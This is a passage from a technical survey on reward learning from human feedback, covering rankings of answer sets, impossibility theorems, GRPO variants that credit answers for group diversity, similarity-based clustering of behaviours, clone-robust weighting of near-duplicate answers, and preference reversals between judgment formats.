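The economist David Kreps proved in 1979 that a ranking of sets fits a model of this kind if it meets two conditions. First, adding options must never make a set worse. Second, if adding some options to a set makes no difference, adding them must still make no difference after the set gains other options. These conditions are weak, so many rankings fit. Barberà and colleagues point out that the same rankings can also arise when people know their tastes but expect some options to become unavailable, so a preference for {A, C} doesn't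 prove that tastes differ. The model also can't represent mutual consistency, because adding an answer that contradicts the others makes a set worse, which the first condition rules out.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand et al., 2026) uses the same idea to train policies. It scores a set by its best member under each possible reward, then averages over the rewards. Suppose two kinds of user are equally likely, each kind wants a different answer, and the chatbot draws two answers independently. Always giving the same answer helps half of the users, whereas giving each answer half the time produces at least one right answer for 75% of them. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the even split is the only optimal policy.

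They prefer this approach to adding a diversity bonus, which can favor a policy that gives varied but worse answers. But the developer has to supply the possible rewards and their probabilities, and anonymous pairwise comparisons often can't provide that information, as discussed in the section on groups of judges.

### The Kannai–Peleg theorem

Now consider the case in which some unknown process picks one member of the set. Two conditions on the ranking then look reasonable:

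- **Dominance:** adding an item that is better than every member improves the set, and adding one that is worse than every member makes it worse.
- **Independence:** if one set beats another, adding the same new item to both doesn't reverse the result.

*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) calls both conditions "very plausible" when a person knows which outcomes are possible but has no idea how likely each one is. Yet Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, prove that no ranking of all the nonempty subsets of a set can meet both conditions if the set has six or more items. They assume that the single items have a strict order and that the ranking compares every pair of subsets without cycles.

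Some familiar rules clearly fail. Adding up rewards violates dominance, because adding C to {A} raises the total even though C is worse than A. Averaging violates independence. {A} has a higher average than {A′, C}, at 0.9 against 0.79, but if we add a useless answer worth 0 to both sets, the averages become 0.45 and 0.53. The theorem shows that every other rule fails too. With items numbered from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), the proof has three steps:

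1. Every set ties with the set of its best and worst members. For example, {1} beats {1, 2, 3} by dominance, so adding 4 to both makes {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. Also, {2, 3, 4} beats {4}, so adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 3, 4} at least as good as {1, 4}.
2. Suppose {3} beats {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. By step 1, {3, 4, 5, 6} is then at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But the second set is the first plus a better item, so dominance says it must win.
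3. So {2, 5} must be at least as good as {3}, which means that it beats {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}. By step 1, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is then at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But the first set is the second plus a worse item, so dominance says it must lose.

Judges can still rank sets, but a developer can't require their rankings to meet all these conditions. Which condition to drop depends on the purpose of the labels.

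A developer who wants variety has to drop independence, because A′ beats C alone, but {A, C} beats {A, A′} once A is added to both. *Ranking Sets of Possibly Interacting Objects Using Shapley Extensions* observes that most conditions in this literature are meant to prevent interactions between objects. A label for variety has to capture those interactions. If the user receives every answer, dominance is the natural condition to drop, since a second good idea can help even if it is worse than the first.

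Another option is to leave some pairs of sets unranked. Kannai and Peleg show that both conditions hold if one set counts as at least as good as another only when its best and worst members are at least as good as the other's best and worst, respectively. A labeling form would then need a "can't compare" button.

A developer can also avoid such impossibility results by leaving certain sets out of the ranking. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) shows that removing only the set of the two worst items makes the conditions compatible, but removing a set that contains both the best and the worst item doesn't help. Many developers compare only sets of equal size, so dominance, which compares a set with a larger one, never applies.

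### Comparing whole sets in pairs

Pairwise comparisons can also reveal how a set's members work together if judges compare whole sets. A developer can treat each set as a single behavior and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. Unlimited comparisons then identify every set's reward up to a shift, including any value that comes from variety or consistency. The limit in the first example came from rewarding single answers, not from comparing things in pairs.

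The number of sets makes them difficult to compare. Twenty answers form 15,504 different sets of five, and a hundred answers form about 75 million. Even if judges made no errors and could state the exact gap between two sets, a developer would need at least 15,503 comparisons to place all the sets from twenty answers on one scale, compared with 19 for the twenty answers individually. For each comparison of sets, the judge also has to read up to ten answers and remember how they relate to each other.

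A developer can reduce the work by assuming that answers interact only in pairs. The value of every set of five then depends on only 190 numbers, one for each pair of answers. But if all the sets have the same size, comparisons can't separate an answer's own value from its interactions. For example, lowering an answer's own value by 0.4 and raising its interaction with each other answer by 0.1 leaves the value of every set of five unchanged, because the answer has four partners in any set that includes it. Labels on single answers would separate the two, as they did for C.

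### Consistency checks on forecasts

The assumption that only pairs interact can hide problems in larger sets. Suppose a chatbot says that three candidates in an election have a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of winning. Only one can win, so the chances can't add up to more than 100%, but these add up to 120%. No two of them add up to more than 100%, so a judge who saw only two at a time would miss the error.

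Judges can detect this inconsistency before the election. A label for accuracy has to wait for the result, but a label for consistency needs only the forecasts and the rules of probability. Many other checks work in the same way:

- The chances that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%.
- An event can't be more likely to happen by 2028 than by 2030.
- The chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one.
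- The chance that A and B both happen must equal the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens.

The size of a violation also limits how accurate the forecasts can be. In the earlier example, the chatbot gives a 70% chance of rain and a 45% chance of no rain, which add up to 115%, so at least one forecast must be off by at least 7.5 percentage points. Someone who trusted both would also be certain to lose money. They would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 45 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, spending $1.15 to win exactly $1.

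As with other set labels, the result doesn't show which member is wrong. The true chances of rain and no rain could be 70% and 30%, or 55% and 45%. Forecasts can also be consistent but wrong. A chatbot that gives a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance of no rain passes the check even if the true chance of rain is 70%, so developers who train on consistency still need some forecasts whose outcomes they know.

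### How training can discard a set label

A set label, however accurate, helps only if the training method uses it. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Subtracting the average removes random variation between groups without changing the expected direction of training. This works because an answer usually doesn't affect the others' rewards.

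A bonus for diversity breaks this assumption. Suppose the group has two answers, and each gets a bonus of 0.5 if the other is different. Without the bonus, A's reward is 0.9 and C's is 0.7, so their advantages over the average are +0.1 and −0.1. With the bonus, the rewards are 1.4 and 1.2, but the advantages are the same, because subtracting the average removes a bonus that both answers receive. Training makes C less likely, even though both answers got the bonus because C was there.

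Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze larger groups in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. An answer that differs from the rest raises its own bonus, and it raises the other answers' bonuses by the same amount in total. An objective for the whole group should count both gains, but GRPO counts the answer's own gain and subtracts part of the others' gain. In a group of K answers, the bonus therefore gets only (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)) of its proper weight. This fraction is 0 for two answers, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it stays below one half for any group size.

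A label shared by the whole group contributes nothing to the advantages, whatever the group's size. If a judge gives four answers a joint score of 0.8 and the developer assigns 0.8 to each, the average is also 0.8, so every advantage is 0.

Raising the bonus can sometimes compensate. For bonuses like the one in the example, tripling the bonus gives the right training direction in groups of four. In groups of two, the bonus disappears, so no multiplier works. No multiplier works in general, either, when the bonus also depends on each answer's quality, as in some published methods.

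Gao and colleagues propose a correction called Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. The table shows both methods applied to a group containing A, A′ and C. Each answer gets a bonus of 0.25 for each of the other two that isn't a near-copy of it. When one answer is left out, the remaining two get 0.5 each if they aren't near-copies.

| Answer | Reward with bonus | GRPO: reward minus the group's average | Group's average without this answer | Team-GRPO: change in the group's average |
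| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.15 | −0.01 | 1.29 | −0.13 |
| A′ | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.30 | −0.14 |
| C | 1.20 | +0.04 | 0.89 | +0.27 |

Team-GRPO then multiplies the last column by the group's size. It gives the bonus four times as much weight, relative to quality, as GRPO does. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Team-GRPO estimates the missing value from the remaining answer and the rest of the training batch.

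### Matching opinions and keeping answers varied

Gao and colleagues tested the correction with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. Each answer's reward was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the share of the other answers in the group that matched it. On average, this reward is highest when the model gives each answer as often as people do.

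Their formulas predict what each method would do if 70% of people said yes and 30% said no:

| Training method | Predicted share of yes answers |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO with groups of two or four | 100% |
| GRPO with groups of eight | 97% |
| No subtraction of the group's average | 90% |
| Team-GRPO | 70% |

Error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's share and the public's share for each answer. A model that always gives the same answer when people split evenly between two has an error of 0.5. On 510 new questions, the untrained model had an error of 0.20. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. After GRPO training, at least 90% of the model's answers were the same on 97% of the test items. With groups of four or eight, GRPO's error was 0.18, slightly better than no training.

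A second experiment used NoveltyBench, in which a model generates ten answers to each open-ended prompt. The benchmark's utility score adds up the quality of the answers that differ from earlier ones, giving later answers less weight.

| Model | Utility of the set | Different answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
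| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

GRPO produced the highest-scoring first answers but less varied sets, so a developer who checked only single answers would conclude that it was the better method. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two answered 23 seven times out of ten, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes.

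Increasing the weight of the diversity bonus made this loss of variety worse in an experiment that used GRPO with groups of two. Each answer's reward was its quality multiplied by a factor that grew with its distance from the other answer. Both answers had the same factor, so the difference between their rewards was the difference in quality times that factor. A larger weight widened this gap most when the answers were most different, which pushed the policy toward the better one even faster.

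An AI reward model supplied the quality scores in training, and models also scored the benchmark results. A second AI judge confirmed Team-GRPO's advantage on 100 of the prompts. The survey experiment used people's opinions, but each person had answered the questions alone, and nobody judged a set of the model's answers. These results are good evidence that training can use a set label, but they don't show how reliably people could supply one.

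### Other ways to divide credit

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects a diversity bonus by adding it after GRPO has subtracted the group's average. It rates the similarity between answers from 0 to 1 and scores a group's diversity as the average of −log(1 + similarity). An answer's credit is the group's diversity with it minus the group's diversity without it. If A and A′ have a similarity of 1 and C has a similarity of 0 to both, C gets a credit of +0.42, while A and A′ each get −0.27.

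The method improved the accuracy of single answers to mathematics problems as well as the variety of answers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8% with SetPO added. On number puzzles, a smaller model found at least two different correct solutions to 415 puzzles, up from 351. Variety may improve accuracy because a model that keeps trying different approaches during training is more likely to find ones that work. The gain may not carry over to tasks without a correct answer. On NoveltyBench, the more varied model gave slightly worse first answers than the GRPO model.

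Set reinforcement learning can use any score for a whole set, whereas SetPO needs a formula that can score a group again with one answer missing. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) defines set reinforcement learning as training on an objective that no reward for single answers can reproduce on average. The policy writes more answers than a set needs, and the developer forms several sets from them. Each set gets one score, and each answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, relative to the average score of all the sets.

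For the rainy afternoon, the three possible pairs score 1.28, 1.60 and 1.58, with an average of 1.49. C appears in the two best pairs, so its credit is +0.10, while A and A′ get −0.05 and −0.06. The shared score does not cancel out because this method compares sets with other sets, not answers with others in the same set.

Hamid and colleagues use set labels to train a model that makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, then reads them and writes a final answer. A set of attempts scores well if the final answers based on it are often correct. A failed attempt can therefore receive credit for containing an idea that another attempt lacked. When the model could use more attempts and combine them, it performed up to 15% better than one trained with GRPO.

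Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization*, combine the two approaches to design molecules and proteins. They compare the diversity of several groups, then give more of the credit for a diverse group to the members that contributed most to its diversity. They scale quality and diversity from 0 to 1 and measure the smallest distance a model can reach from a perfect score on both. For proteins, this distance fell from 0.65 with GRPO to 0.35 with the new method.

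| Method | How an answer gets credit for the set | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team-GRPO | Change in the group's average reward when it is included | A way to score the group without each answer |
| SetPO | Change in the group's diversity when it is included | A measure of similarity, and at least three answers |
| Set reinforcement learning | Average score of the sets that contain it, relative to all the sets | More answers than one set needs, and a score for each set |

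If people supply the labels, the cost depends largely on the last column. Team-GRPO would need a judge to score each group of eight answers nine times, once in full and once with each answer left out. With set reinforcement learning, the developer can choose how many sets to have judged, though fewer sets give a noisier estimate of each answer's credit. In the experiment on opinions, Gao and colleagues found the two methods almost equally accurate, with errors of 0.074 for Team-GRPO and 0.078 for a form of set reinforcement learning in groups of four.

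## Sorting behaviors into groups by similarity

To label a set of answers for variety, somebody must first decide which answers are near-copies of each other. A cluster judgment supplies that decision by sorting behaviors into groups without rating them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to treat a minor burn. Cool running water is the right treatment, while ice can damage the skin.

| Answer | Style | Advice | Reward |
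| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | Numbered steps | Cool water | 2 |
| X | Numbered steps | Ice | −2 |
| Y | Friendly paragraph | Cool water | 1 |
| Z | Friendly paragraph | Ice | −3 |

A judge who sorts by advice groups W with Y and X with Z, while one who sorts by style groups W with X and Y with Z.

### Three ways to ask

In free sorting, the judge sorts behaviors into as many piles as seem right. Error-free answers identify a partition of the behaviors into non-overlapping groups, but they don't show how far apart the groups are. Another judge might draw finer distinctions and make twice as many piles.

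The developer can instead show two answers and ask whether they are the same or different. If A being the same as B and B the same as C always means that A is the same as C, the judge can compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. Sorting 100 answers into five groups then takes at most 485 questions, instead of one for each of the 4,950 pairs. But the judgments may not follow this rule, and then they don't divide the answers into separate groups. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* that the first of three messages can be close to the second, and the second to the third, when the first and third are not close.

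A third option is to show three behaviors and ask which two are most alike. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) uses this format because people find it hard to say whether two things are similar without a threshold, and are better at relative judgments. For W, X and Y, the answer shows whether the judge cares more about style or advice. In a variant, the developer picks one behavior as the anchor and asks which of the other two is closer to it.

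Triplets don't compare every pair of distances. If the judge bases similarity on advice, each triplet of burn answers shows either that W and Y are close or that X and Z are close, but none shows which pair is closer. Comparing those two distances requires a question about all four answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) notes that asking every such question gives the complete order of the distances, but considers triplets more natural for human subjects.

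Even the complete order of the distances doesn't fix their sizes. Three behaviors on a line might be 1, 2 and 3 units apart, or 1, 5 and 6. Adding behaviors leaves less freedom, and *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) shows that if the behaviors are points in ordinary space and there are enough of them, comparing distances fixes the layout except for shifting, rotating, reflecting and rescaling. According to *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019), this takes roughly n × d × log n triplets (questions with an anchor) for n behaviors in d dimensions. For 100 behaviors in two dimensions, that is about 900 of the 485,100 possible triplets.

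Judges also make mistakes. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016) explains that recovering exact distances from noisy triplets requires a known link between the distances and the chance of each answer. For rewards, the Bradley–Terry curve similarly links the difference between two rewards to the chance of each preference.

### Why similarity doesn't show which group is better

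Reversing the sign of every reward in the burn example gives W = −2, X = 2, Y = −1 and Z = 3. The best answer becomes the worst, but the styles, the advice and the sizes of the gaps between rewards stay the same. A judge would therefore sort the answers as before, and no number of similarity judgments could show which set of rewards is right.

If judges assess similarity only by how good the answers are, and there are many answers, triplets can determine the rewards except for a shift, a scale and the direction (which end is better). One error-free comparison between two unequal answers then determines the direction for every answer. If judges go by anything else, the groups could be in any order of reward, so sorting answers into five groups is consistent with all 120 possible orders.

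*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore treats similarity questions as a way to learn a representation, meaning the features a reward can later depend on, rather than the reward itself. That is enough for some purposes. For example, *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) uses similarity triplets to help people find new behaviors in robot swarms, where the aim is to find different behaviors, not necessarily better ones.

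### When groups save comparisons

If 100 answers fall into five groups, and all the answers in a group have the same reward, the developer can pick one representative from each group and compare only those. Under the Bradley–Terry model, k − 1 pairs are enough to measure every reward gap between k groups, as long as the pairs link all the groups together. Five groups therefore need 4 pairs, while 100 ungrouped answers would need 99. At 1,000 comparisons per pair, grouping reduces the total from 99,000 comparisons to 4,000.

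Which groups the developer compares affects precision. If the developer links the groups in a chain, the estimated gap between the first and last groups combines the errors of four estimates, so its margin of error is twice that of a single link. Comparing every group with the same central group leaves at most two links between any two groups.

With error-free judges, four comparisons can confirm the order of five groups, but only if the developer already knows which groups are neighbors. Finding the order from scratch can take seven. Sorting the answers into groups also takes work, which reduces the saving. Sorting 100 answers into five groups can take up to 485 same-or-different questions. Together with the seven comparisons, that is not much less than the 525 or so error-free comparisons needed to order 100 unequal answers directly. Grouping is most useful when judges make errors, when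 sorting is quick, or when the developer can use the same groups for many rewards.

Rewards within a group don't have to be equal. If every answer's reward is within 0.2 of its representative's, and two representatives' rewards differ by more than 0.4, then every answer in the higher representative's group has a higher reward than every answer in the other group.

### When people sort by style

Much depends on how the developer sorts the four burn answers. Both sortings produce two groups, so the developer needs only one pair of representatives. Suppose the developer gives each answer its representative's reward, all four answers start out equally likely, and β is 1.

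| Sorting | Representatives | Fitted gap | How often the trained policy recommends ice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By advice | W and X | 4 | 2% |
| By style | W and Y | 1 | 50% |

Sorting by advice gives the same figure as training on the true rewards. Sorting by style puts a harmful answer and a harmless one in each group, so training can't make the harmful answers rarer. X is given W's reward and appears 37% of the time. Choosing other representatives would not help, because X would still have the same reward as W, and Z the same as Y.

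Comparing W with X would expose the problem, since W would win 98% of the time instead of 50%. Spot checks are less reliable when the harmful answer is rare. If one answer in a group of 20 is harmful, a developer who compares a harmless representative with five other members has only a 26% chance of including the harmful one. The developer could tell judges to sort by safety, but would need to know in advance which feature matters.

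### An early test with robots

Bobu and colleagues wanted to use one set of similarity judgments for many rewards. A robot carrying coffee might need to stay low over the table to protect a favorite mug, or high above it to avoid a steaming meal. These rewards differ, but both depend on height above the table. The researchers therefore learned the features first, from similarity judgments on triplets, and learned the reward later from comparisons.

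The judge watches three trajectories and picks the two most similar, P₁ and P₂, leaving N as the odd one out. A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and d is the squared distance between two such lists. Training minimizes:

loss = max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

The loss is zero when P₁ and P₂ are closer to each other than either is to N, by a margin of at least α. Suppose α is 1, d(P₁, P₂) is 1, d(P₁, N) is 3 and d(P₂, N) is 1.5. The first term is zero and the second is 0.5, so training pushes P₂ and N apart and pulls P₂ toward P₁. Without the margin, the network could get zero loss by giving every trajectory the same features. A second network then learns each person's reward from pairwise comparisons, using these features and the Bradley–Terry model.

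The researchers first tested the method on two simulated tasks, each with four known features. In one, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid past two obstacles and a laptop. In the other, a robot arm moves over a table near a laptop and a person, and each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers. They compared the features the method learned with features learned from an equal number of preference comparisons, features learned without human labels, and features from an untrained random network.

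With 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL's features predicted the true features better than any alternative on both tasks. Rewards built on SIRL's features also predicted new preferences better. With only 100 questions on the arm task, SIRL without other pretraining did no better than random features. Features learned from preferences were often worse than random ones, perhaps because they reflected coincidences in the training data.

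The user study had 10 participants aged 20 to 28, most with technical backgrounds. It used the arm task with two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions and then made 100 preference comparisons for an assigned scenario, such as keeping the arm high because of smoke in the kitchen.

The features learned from everyone's similarity answers predicted the true features twice as well as random features did. The researchers then trained a reward on 70 of each person's comparisons and tested it on the other 30. SIRL predicted these better than random features did (p = 0.02, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time). It also did better when they left that person's similarity answers out of the training data (p = 0.04), so people can benefit from others' judgments.

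The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The study also compared SIRL only with random features, so it doesn't show whether the same effort would be better spent on more preference comparisons. The researchers had told participants which two features mattered, yet some still struggled to weigh one against the other, a difficulty that judges of W, X and Y also face.

### Later versions of the triplet method

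*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to video. A simulated judge ranks three videos by reward, and training places the best one closer to the second than to the third. With 150 triplets, robots trained this way did as well as robots trained on the true reward when the task was to avoid a certain area. When the task was to push objects together, they did better than robots trained on a reward model fitted directly to the same triplets.

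These judgments are based on the reward, not purely on similarity. Turning the rankings into distances still loses the information about which videos are better, because if the first video's reward is closer to the second's than to the third's, it remains closer when the signs of all the rewards are reversed. The method restores this information with ten expert demonstrations, which show the robot what to aim for.

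Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested ranked triplets on videos of differently shaped robots, some of which failed at the task. They used known examples of the goal to set the direction in which reward increases, so the reward is higher when the robot is closer to the goal. Methods that used human feedback often produced rewards that worked for a new robot shape, but they didn't perform as well as training on good demonstrations alone.

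*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) infers similarity from users' browsing instead of asking them similarity questions. While users browse about 100 behaviors to customize a robot, the program records which ones they explore and which they ignore. It then forms triplets, each with two behaviors from one of these sets and one from the other. This requires no extra effort from users, but two behaviors that a user ignored may have little else in common.

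### How a near-copy can change the winner

Groups also matter to developers who collect only pairwise comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers tend to cluster around a few main ideas, so the same answer can appear in many wordings. The number of wordings may reflect how the developer sampled the answers more than what people want.

Suppose 100 judges compare two answers, A and B, and 55 prefer A. The developer then adds B′, a near-copy of B that every judge ranks just below B. Each judge gives an answer one Borda point for every answer they rank below it.

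| Answer | Points from the 55 who prefer A | Points from the 45 who prefer B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| B′ | 0 | 45 | 45 |

B now wins, although no one's preference between A and B has changed. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda score, so B also gets the highest fitted reward.

B gains here because it beats B′ 100 times. But a near-copy can change the winner even if judges are indifferent between the copy and the original. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows this with three answers and three groups of judges. Each total below is the sum of an answer's win rates, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

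| Answer | Win rate against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total after adding an exact copy of c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy makes comparisons with c count twice. This helps b, which usually beats c, more than it helps a, which usually loses to c.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but there is no clear cutoff for how similar paraphrases must be to merge them. Nash learning would still choose A in the first example, because A beats both B and B′. But Halpern and colleagues note that even very close copies can change the outcome of the underlying voting rule. If 51% of judges prefer a reworded version of A to the original, and the new version also beats everything else, the policy switches to it completely.

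### Giving near-copies a shared weight

Procaccia and colleagues reweight answers instead of removing them. They represent each answer as a point in a space of features. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies split the weight that a single answer would otherwise receive. Each comparison then counts in the Bradley–Terry penalty in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

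If a and b each have a weight of one third, and c and its copy share the remaining third, the weighted average win rates are 53% for a and 50% for b. These are the same as before the developer added the copy, so a wins again.

They prove that adding a near-copy changes the existing rewards by as little as the developer wants, if the copy is close enough to the original, and that the two get almost the same reward. The proof bounds these changes by a constant times the square root of the distance between the original and the copy. It assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair and a limit on how quickly each judge's reward can change with distance.

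The last assumption matters for A and B. Suppose A has a weight of one half, and B and B′ have a quarter each. If judges are indifferent between B and B′, A's weighted win rate is 52.5% and B's is 47.5%, so A wins. But if everyone prefers B to B′, as in the first example, B's rate rises to 60% and B still wins. B′ is then not a near-copy in the sense the guarantee requires, however similar the wording. Ignoring comparisons between B and B′ would make A win again, but the labels would no longer show that B is better than B′.

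Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and play three types of judge with different tastes. They then added descriptions of restaurants, which are similar to those of food. With 1,000 comparisons in each dataset, the additions changed the standard method's highest-rated topic from romance to art, but hardly affected the weighted method's rewards. A reversal was likely because the researchers had given the judges the same pattern of preferences as in the example with a, b and c. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

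In real datasets, each new answer may appear in only one comparison, but the proof assumes unlimited data. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one alternative. This would give each alternative more comparisons, but it would also hide any harmful answer grouped with harmless ones.

### Choosing the measure of similarity

The weights can be uneven within a group. In one example from Procaccia and colleagues, an answer has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy gives the copy 0.395 and leaves the original with only 0.025, because the copy lies between the original and most of the remaining space. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize the method for such jumps. The jumps do little harm to a reward fit if judges value the two answers almost equally, because only their combined weight matters then.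 They would matter more if a developer used the weights to decide how often to show each answer.

Berriaud and colleagues avoid the jumps by averaging over many similarity thresholds. At each threshold, they link all the answers that are close enough, group those with exactly the same links, and give every group an equal share of the weight. If B and B′ are 0.1 apart, A is far away, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, A gets a weight of 0.47, and B and B′ get 0.27 each. The method works with any measure of distance, but the developer has to supply one.

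Halpern and colleagues likewise note that the guarantee of Procaccia and colleagues holds only relative to the chosen features and distances. A measure based on wording might place "use cool water, never ice" only 0.01 away from "use cool water, then ice". If their rewards differ by 4, rewards can change by 400 per unit of distance, and the guarantee would cover only copies much closer than 0.01 apart. The weighting would also treat the two answers as near-copies that share a weight, so comparisons that reveal the danger would count for less.

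People's similarity judgments could provide a better measure. Even unlimited triplets leave the position, rotation and scale of the whole space undetermined, which doesn't matter here because the weights of Procaccia and colleagues depend only on which answer is nearest to each point. But if the judges sort by style, the learned measure would still place the two pieces of advice about ice close together.

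## Combining formats and testing for what each one missed

The results so far assume that the same reward underlies a judge's answers in every format. For example, a full ranking contains the best pick only if the answer judges rank first is the one they would choose when asked for a favorite. If the form of the question changes how people judge, two formats measure different rewards, and collecting more labels won't remove the difference.

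### How the question changes the answer

Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was the new-looking one and $20 if it was the torn one, but people who saw both offered more for the torn one. Hsee explains that a torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many studies with similar reversals.

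A chatbot's summary of a rental contract could have the same problem. A judge who sees only one summary can tell whether it reads well but may not notice that it leaves out a clause. A second summary that includes the clause would make the omission visible. Ratings of single summaries might therefore favor polish, while comparisons might favor completeness.

Judgments of sets can reverse too. An experiment by Hsee (1998) used two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller set more favorably, but when people saw both, they preferred the larger one. They judged as if they were averaging the pieces when they saw one set and adding them up when they saw both, so a pooling function that fits separate judgments of sets may fail on comparisons.

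*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* suggests that whether people see options separately or together can matter more than the kind of answer they give. In its experiments, people either chose between gambles or set a selling price for them. With both methods, they preferred the riskier gambles when they saw them separately and the safer ones when they saw them together.

For chatbot answers, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same answers contradicted each other in 60% of cases, for both people and AI judges. Ties explain part of this, since people rated two answers equal 40.8% of the time but ranked them equal only 30.9% of the time. When the ratings favored one answer, the rankings agreed more often than not. But two unrelated sets of labels with these shares of ties, and with wins split evenly, would disagree about 67% of the time,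 so 60% is not much better than chance. The 60% figure doesn't show how much of the conflict comes from the format, because judges also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement in a later dataset, with a correlation of 0.90 between people's preferences and the differences in their helpfulness ratings. However, the judges saw both answers while rating each one, so even the ratings were joint evaluations. The researchers also averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair, which removes much of the inconsistency. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, judges preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

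The order of the answers on the screen may also affect judges' choices. Judges in this dataset preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Wang and colleagues contrast this small difference with position biases of 25% to 75% in 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

### Differences that judges overlook

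Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies judges who notice only part of the difference between two answers. The reward is the value a judge would give an answer after considering everything relevant. The log odds, meaning the logarithm of the odds that X beats Y, are then:

log odds = default + attention × (reward of X − reward of Y)

The default covers habits such as choosing the longer answer. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the default is 0 and attention is always 1. If X wins 60% of the time, the log odds are 0.4, and at least three explanations fit:

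| Explanation | Reward gap | Attention | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X is slightly better | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| X is much better, but judges mostly miss the difference | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| X is worse, but habit favors it | −1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Xing proves that if defaults can differ between pairs, any rewards can fit any set of win rates. If there are no defaults but attention can vary, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair will fit. The earlier results on learning gap sizes from win rates don't apply here, because they require one curve for all pairs.

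Uneven attention can also put the fitted rewards in the wrong order. Suppose summary A covers the whole contract in a few paragraphs, B is a bulleted list that omits one clause, and C is the same list with another bullet missing. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. B and C are easy to compare because they differ by one bullet, but comparing A with either list takes careful reading. B might then beat C 88% of the time, while A beats each of the others only 60% of the time. Most annotators prefer the better summary in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward of 1.11 and A 0.98, with C at 0. The fit follows Borda scores, as in the section on pooled comparisons, and B's frequent wins over C raise its score above A's.

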